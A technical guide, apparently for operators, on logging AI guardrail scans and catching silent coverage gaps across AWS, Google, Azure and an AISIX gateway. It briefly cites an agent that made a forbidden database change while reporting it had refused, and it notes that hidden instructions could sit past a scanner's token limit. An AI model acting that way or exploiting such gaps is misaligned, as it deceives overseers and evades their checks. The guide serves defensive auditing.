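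The overnight scan adds an entry and leaves the first outcome unchanged. If the software changed that outcome to "match", the operator would appear to have knowingly allowed a violation. If the software changed it to "no match after a full scan", nobody could tell that the model had received 30,000 tokens before any scanner read them.

The guardrail should create the record as soon as the contract arrives, with the outcome "not scanned", and add the result when the scan ends. If the guardrail crashes during the scan, the unfinished record remains as evidence. Consecutive record numbers make a missing record easier to notice.

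The software that runs the model should fill in the field for tokens sent to the model, because the guardrail's log may be wrong. *No Task Fails Every Time* describes a similar problem with AI agents. One model made a forbidden database change in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused. Anyone grading only the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe. A guardrail's log could likewise show "denied" for a contract the model received anyway.

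### What existing products record

When software sends text to a guardrail in Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, the response includes the number of characters "guarded", the total number, the guardrail's version and whether it intervened, according to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*. The counts don't show which part of the text was covered. If a guardrail covered only a quarter of a contract, they would be about 45,000 and 180,000 whether it was the first quarter or the last.

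AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* counts images separately from text, so full text coverage can't hide an unscanned image. However, *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* marks both text counts as optional and defines the total only as "The total text characters by the guardrail coverage", which could mean all the text in the request or only the text that the guardrail received. An operator should measure the text independently and treat a missing count as unknown.

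Google has improved how Model Armor reports results for long texts. Google Cloud said in June 2025 that when a text exceeded a filter's limit, "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". The limit for prompt injection was then 2,000 tokens. A 40,000-token contract would have produced an ordinary result, with no sign to the calling software that anything was missing. Now, if the filter finds no match in a text over its limit, it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of NO_MATCH_FOUND, with a message giving the reason.

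Software can still lose this distinction by reading the wrong field. In Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the overall match state has only two values, MATCH_FOUND and NO_MATCH_FOUND, and the explanation of the second is that "input passed all filters". A contract that one filter skipped and the others found clean would presumably get NO_MATCH_FOUND too. A separate field, the invocation result, shows whether all the filters ran. An operator could combine the two fields like this:

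| Overall match state | Invocation result | Outcome to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATCH_FOUND | Any | Match |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | SUCCESS | No match after a full scan |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | PARTIAL | No match after a partial scan |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | FAILURE | Not scanned, or scan failed |

Even a SUCCESS result may not mean a full scan. Model Armor checks up to 256 links in a text, and Google Cloud describes no special result for a text with more.

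The operator should also keep the message that comes with EXECUTION_SKIPPED, because the code alone can mean a server fault, a permission problem or text that was too long.

The record also needs to include the token limit in force when the scan ran. Google's documentation has given Model Armor's prompt-injection limit as 2,000, 10,000 and 65,536 tokens. Under the 2,000-token limit, a 40,000-token contract would have had a weakened scan without warning. Under the 10,000-token limit, the gap in scanning would have been flagged, and under the 65,536-token limit, the whole contract would have been scanned.

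Azure OpenAI reports a missing scan in the response itself. Microsoft's October 2024 documentation shows an error with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". The error is in a field called "content_filter_result", while ordinary results are in the plural "content_filter_results", so a program that checks only the second field could easily miss the error. The program might also take the missing details as a pass, because in Microsoft's basic example an answer that passes carries no filter details. With annotations on, the response lists a result such as "safe" for each category, which is better evidence that the filter ran.

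Azure's asynchronous filter also reports "check_offset", the position up to which it has fully checked the text. Unlike Bedrock's totals, the last logged position shows where checking ended if an answer stops early.

An operator who uses AWS WAF should confirm that its log records both the size of a request's body and the number of bytes scanned. For a contract of about 180,000 bytes and an 8 KB scanning limit, the second number would be 8,192.

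### Gaps in AISIX's bypass records

When a guardrail fails open, AISIX fills the bypass-reason field in the usage record with a short tag for the fault, such as "lakera_timeout" for a timeout at Lakera, an outside scanning service. If the gateway released content it couldn't decode, the tag is "unscannable_body". When a guardrail fails closed, AISIX puts a tag from the same list in the error message, so an operator can trace one outage through both usage records and error messages.

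An empty field is much harder to interpret. *Guardrail Behavior* warns that one doesn't prove the guardrail scanned every byte, and describes several ways content can go unscanned without a tag.

| What happened | Bypass reason |
| --- | --- |
| The guardrail scanned everything and found nothing | Empty |
| An outside scanner timed out, and the operator had chosen to fail open | A tag for the fault |
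| The gateway could not decode the request, and the operator had chosen to fail open | "unscannable_body" |
| A user uploaded a file through the gateway's file route | Empty |
| A streamed answer exceeded the buffer, and the operator had chosen to release such answers | Empty |
| The gateway replaced unreadable bytes in a batch response before scanning it | Empty |
| No guardrail in scope reads answers | Empty |

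All guardrail fields are empty for file uploads, so the audit record doesn't show that a file went unscanned by the gateway, even when a strict guardrail is attached. *Guardrail Behavior* advises operators to scan files before they reach the gateway. Operators should log that scan too, or the record will still have no evidence of it.

The field holds only one reason, so if two scanners fail on the same request, AISIX records only the first failure, and an investigator may never learn about the second.

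A request's audit record can also show both a bypass reason and a guardrail block. For example, the input scanner might time out and the gateway fail open, which passes the unscanned prompt to the model, and another guardrail might then block the answer. An operator who counts bypasses only among unblocked requests would miss this one.

Operators need to read AISIX's running statistics with similar care. The bypass counter includes content that the gateway couldn't decode, but the "bypassed" figures in the timing statistics don't. The timing statistics also label a request "blocked" both when the scanner finds a violation and when it fails. To keep failures out of the violation count, operators need to check a second label, which gives the type of error, or "none" for a violation.

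### Studies of silent failure

Evron's study of security tools uses a strict test of whether a tool skips items silently. A tool passes only if its report, or another file that its documentation lists as output, names the skipped item or includes it in a count of skipped items. A message on the programmer's console isn't enough. A lower total of scanned files isn't enough either, because "7 files scanned" doesn't show that there was an eighth.

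Evron read the code of 12 tools and identified 13 kinds of step at which a real flaw can drop out of the analysis. In one test, six of the tools dropped the same flawed file before its code reached their language models. Five did so without reporting it, and the sixth reported only that it had excluded one item in a folder of tests. Evron ran only the steps that select files, so a model with access to the whole project might still have found the flaw. The tools' maintainers have since fixed many of the faults.

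In one case, a tool that normally counts skipped test files recorded nothing when an earlier step had already removed the file. A guardrail operator can catch this kind of loss by comparing the number of inputs received with the total across the five scan outcomes, since every input should end in exactly one. If 2,000 contracts arrive and the outcomes add up to 1,990, ten are missing, whichever step lost them.

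In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which the automated indicators showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. In about 70% of cases, a person eventually noticed that the output looked wrong.

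For each of the first 15 incidents, Wu also examined whether the audit could have caught it as the audit stood beforehand. The audit would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. For 12, it had no check for that kind of failure. Checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the incidents from recurring.

The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because the study included only incidents that the automated indicators had missed. It also covers a single system, and Wu classified the incidents with the AI model that helped build it. But several of the causes could easily affect a guardrail's log:

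- A summary counted checks that had failed but not checks that had crashed, so it reported that every rule held.
- An error passed through three programs, each of which dropped part of the explanation. The owner saw only "502: Bad Gateway", when the cause was an exhausted quota.
- A backup failed for 60 days. The operating system blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, and the software recorded their empty output as normal.

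Wu's tools now record a blocked check separately from an empty result. A guardrail should do the same when it can't open a file.

*No Task Fails Every Time* audits 76 places in 22 files where the software handles errors. At 41 of them, the error appears in the results or stops the program, while 24 are silent. The audit also lists what happens after each timeout. A tool call that takes over 30 seconds is recorded as failed, but the agent receives only an empty result and continues. If exporting the final database takes over 60 seconds, the software raises an error and, without the export, marks the run invalid instead of giving a verdict.

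The audit found no timeout that silently dropped a run. A less obvious danger was that a database tool returned only 100 rows when a query had no explicit limit, so a truncated export would have looked complete. The software now sets a much higher limit and stops with an error if an export reaches it. The document assistant could use the same safeguard. If its scanner stops after exactly 10,000 tokens, the software should check whether the text continued.

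### Coverage figures and alerts

An operator should track coverage by both requests and tokens, because changes in traffic can move one figure without the other, or move them in opposite directions.

| Traffic | Requests scanned in full | Tokens scanned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Contracts double to 4,000 | 96.1% | 66.3% |
| 100 extra documents of 200,000 tokens | 97.9% | 73.3% |
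| 1,000 extra documents of 10,100 tokens | 97.0% | 79.0% |

The 100 very long documents contain 19 million unscanned tokens but barely change the request figure. The 1,000 slightly long documents raise token coverage because the scanner reads 99% of each, but the last 100 tokens of each, about 75 words, go unscanned and are enough to hold a hidden instruction.

The operator should publish both percentages, the number of requests allowed without a full scan (2,000 a day), and the number of unscanned tokens sent to the model (60 million). These counts depend on the policy as well as the scanner. If the operator denied every contract, the scanner would still leave 60 million tokens unscanned, but the model would receive none of them. A breakdown by document type is also useful, as it is for refusals.

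Alerts should be based on coverage, the share of requests scanned in full, measured over intervals of a few minutes. Suppose the scanner fails for ten minutes during working hours and the assistant allows all 2,080 requests. Coverage is zero for those ten minutes, but coverage for the whole day falls only from 98% to 96%.

A sudden lack of matches should also trigger an alert. If the partial scan normally finds about 4.5 violations a day, the chance of finding none in a day is about 1%. Senders may have learned where the scanner stops, or an update may have broken a rule so that every scan returns "no match".

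None of these figures includes content that bypasses the guardrail. To detect it, the operator can compare the number of requests the guardrail allowed with the number the model received. If the guardrail's log has 99,400 and the model's log has 100,000, 600 requests either bypassed the guardrail or are missing from its log.

### Testing the record

An operator can test the record with a harmless phrase that never appears in real documents. They add a rule that denies any text containing the phrase, then send documents from a test account.

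| Test | Outcome the record should show | Correct disposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase at token 5,000 of a 40,000-token document | Match | Deny |
| Phrase at token 20,000 of a 40,000-token document | No match after a partial scan; tokens 1 to 10,000 read | Whatever the policy sets for long inputs |
| Short document, with the scanner switched off | Not scanned; scanner unavailable | Whatever the policy sets for outages |
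| Short document, with the scanner slowed past its time limit | Scan failed; timeout | Whatever the policy sets for outages |
| Short document with a password | Not scanned; cannot decode | Whatever the policy sets for unreadable files |

The test at token 5,000 confirms that the scanner recognises the phrase. Without it, a missed phrase at token 20,000 might mean only that the rule doesn't work. The operator can send only the test account's requests to a scanner that is off or slow, to avoid exposing other users.

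Each test needs to check both the disposition and the record. A guardrail might correctly deny a request during an outage but log it as a match. It might also allow a long document, as the policy intends, but log it as fully scanned. The operator should also check the model's log to confirm that a denied document never reached the model.

Wu uses a similar method called sabotage validation, which involves breaking something on purpose and confirming that the check reacts. In one case, a new check didn't react because the software looked for each check's code in one field, while 67 checks had theirs in another. All 67 had been running an empty instruction and passing for months. Wu later tried 16 deliberate failures and caught them all only after adding checks for weaknesses that the exercise had exposed.

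Some faults appear only occasionally, so one successful test may not be enough. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, the most capable model tested did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. A single run would have an 84% chance of missing a fault that frequent, and it would take about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A guardrail that mishandles one timeout in six would need about as many tests. The operator should also repeat the tests after every update, since an update can change how failed scans are handled.

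### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, 2 August 2028. A tool that only answers questions about contracts is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if an employer used it to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

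US federal agencies use a catalogue of security controls called NIST SP 800-53, which other organisations can adopt voluntarily. Its current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2020), requires an audit record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved (control AU-3).

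Neither set of rules specifically requires a record of the ranges a scanner read. An operator could arguably meet AU-3 by recording the outcome as just "allowed", so a compliant record may not distinguish unscanned inputs from clean ones.

### Privacy and storage

An audit log can leak the text the guardrail was meant to protect. When Bedrock finds personal information, its response includes a field for the matched text. Model Armor's findings give the type of information and its position instead, which is safer to log. For Maria Jensen's contract, the record needs the label "health record" and the token range, but not her name or illness.

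Old AISIX records may contain secrets from users' requests, according to *Guardrail Behavior*. Operators can write scripts to use as guardrails, and when those scripts ran in monitoring mode, older versions of the gateway could store the scripts' explanations, including any secrets in them. Upgrading protects only new records, so operators still have to restrict access to the old ones.

The fingerprint can also reveal short texts. Someone who suspects that a request contained only a card number could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this, as long as the operator stores the key separately from the log.

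Storage is a smaller problem. If each record takes 2,000 bytes, the assistant produces 200 MB of records a day, or about 37 GB in six months. Saving the full text of every request would take about 227 GB, which is also affordable, so privacy is the better reason to leave it out. But nobody can rescan a contract after the operator has deleted it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of partly scanned contracts until the overnight scan and any review are finished.

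### When logging fails

The log can fail too, for example because its disk is full or its server is down. Control AU-5 of SP 800-53 then requires an alert to the responsible staff and further action that the organisation chooses, such as overwriting the oldest records or shutting the system down.

The document assistant could first save records on the guardrail's own disk, where 10 GB would hold 50 days' worth. If that fails too, it should stop allowing inputs it cannot fully scan, because the operator would have no list of them to check later. Short requests that pass a full scan could reasonably continue for a while, although an investigator would have no evidence of those scans.

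The alert has to work even when the guardrail fails. Wu describes a nine-hour outage during which three independent alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting suppressed messages on both channels, including the one for emergencies. Another program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the system was running.

When logging resumes, the operator should add an entry with the start and end times of the gap and the number of requests the model received during it. Otherwise, someone reading the log later might assume the model received none.
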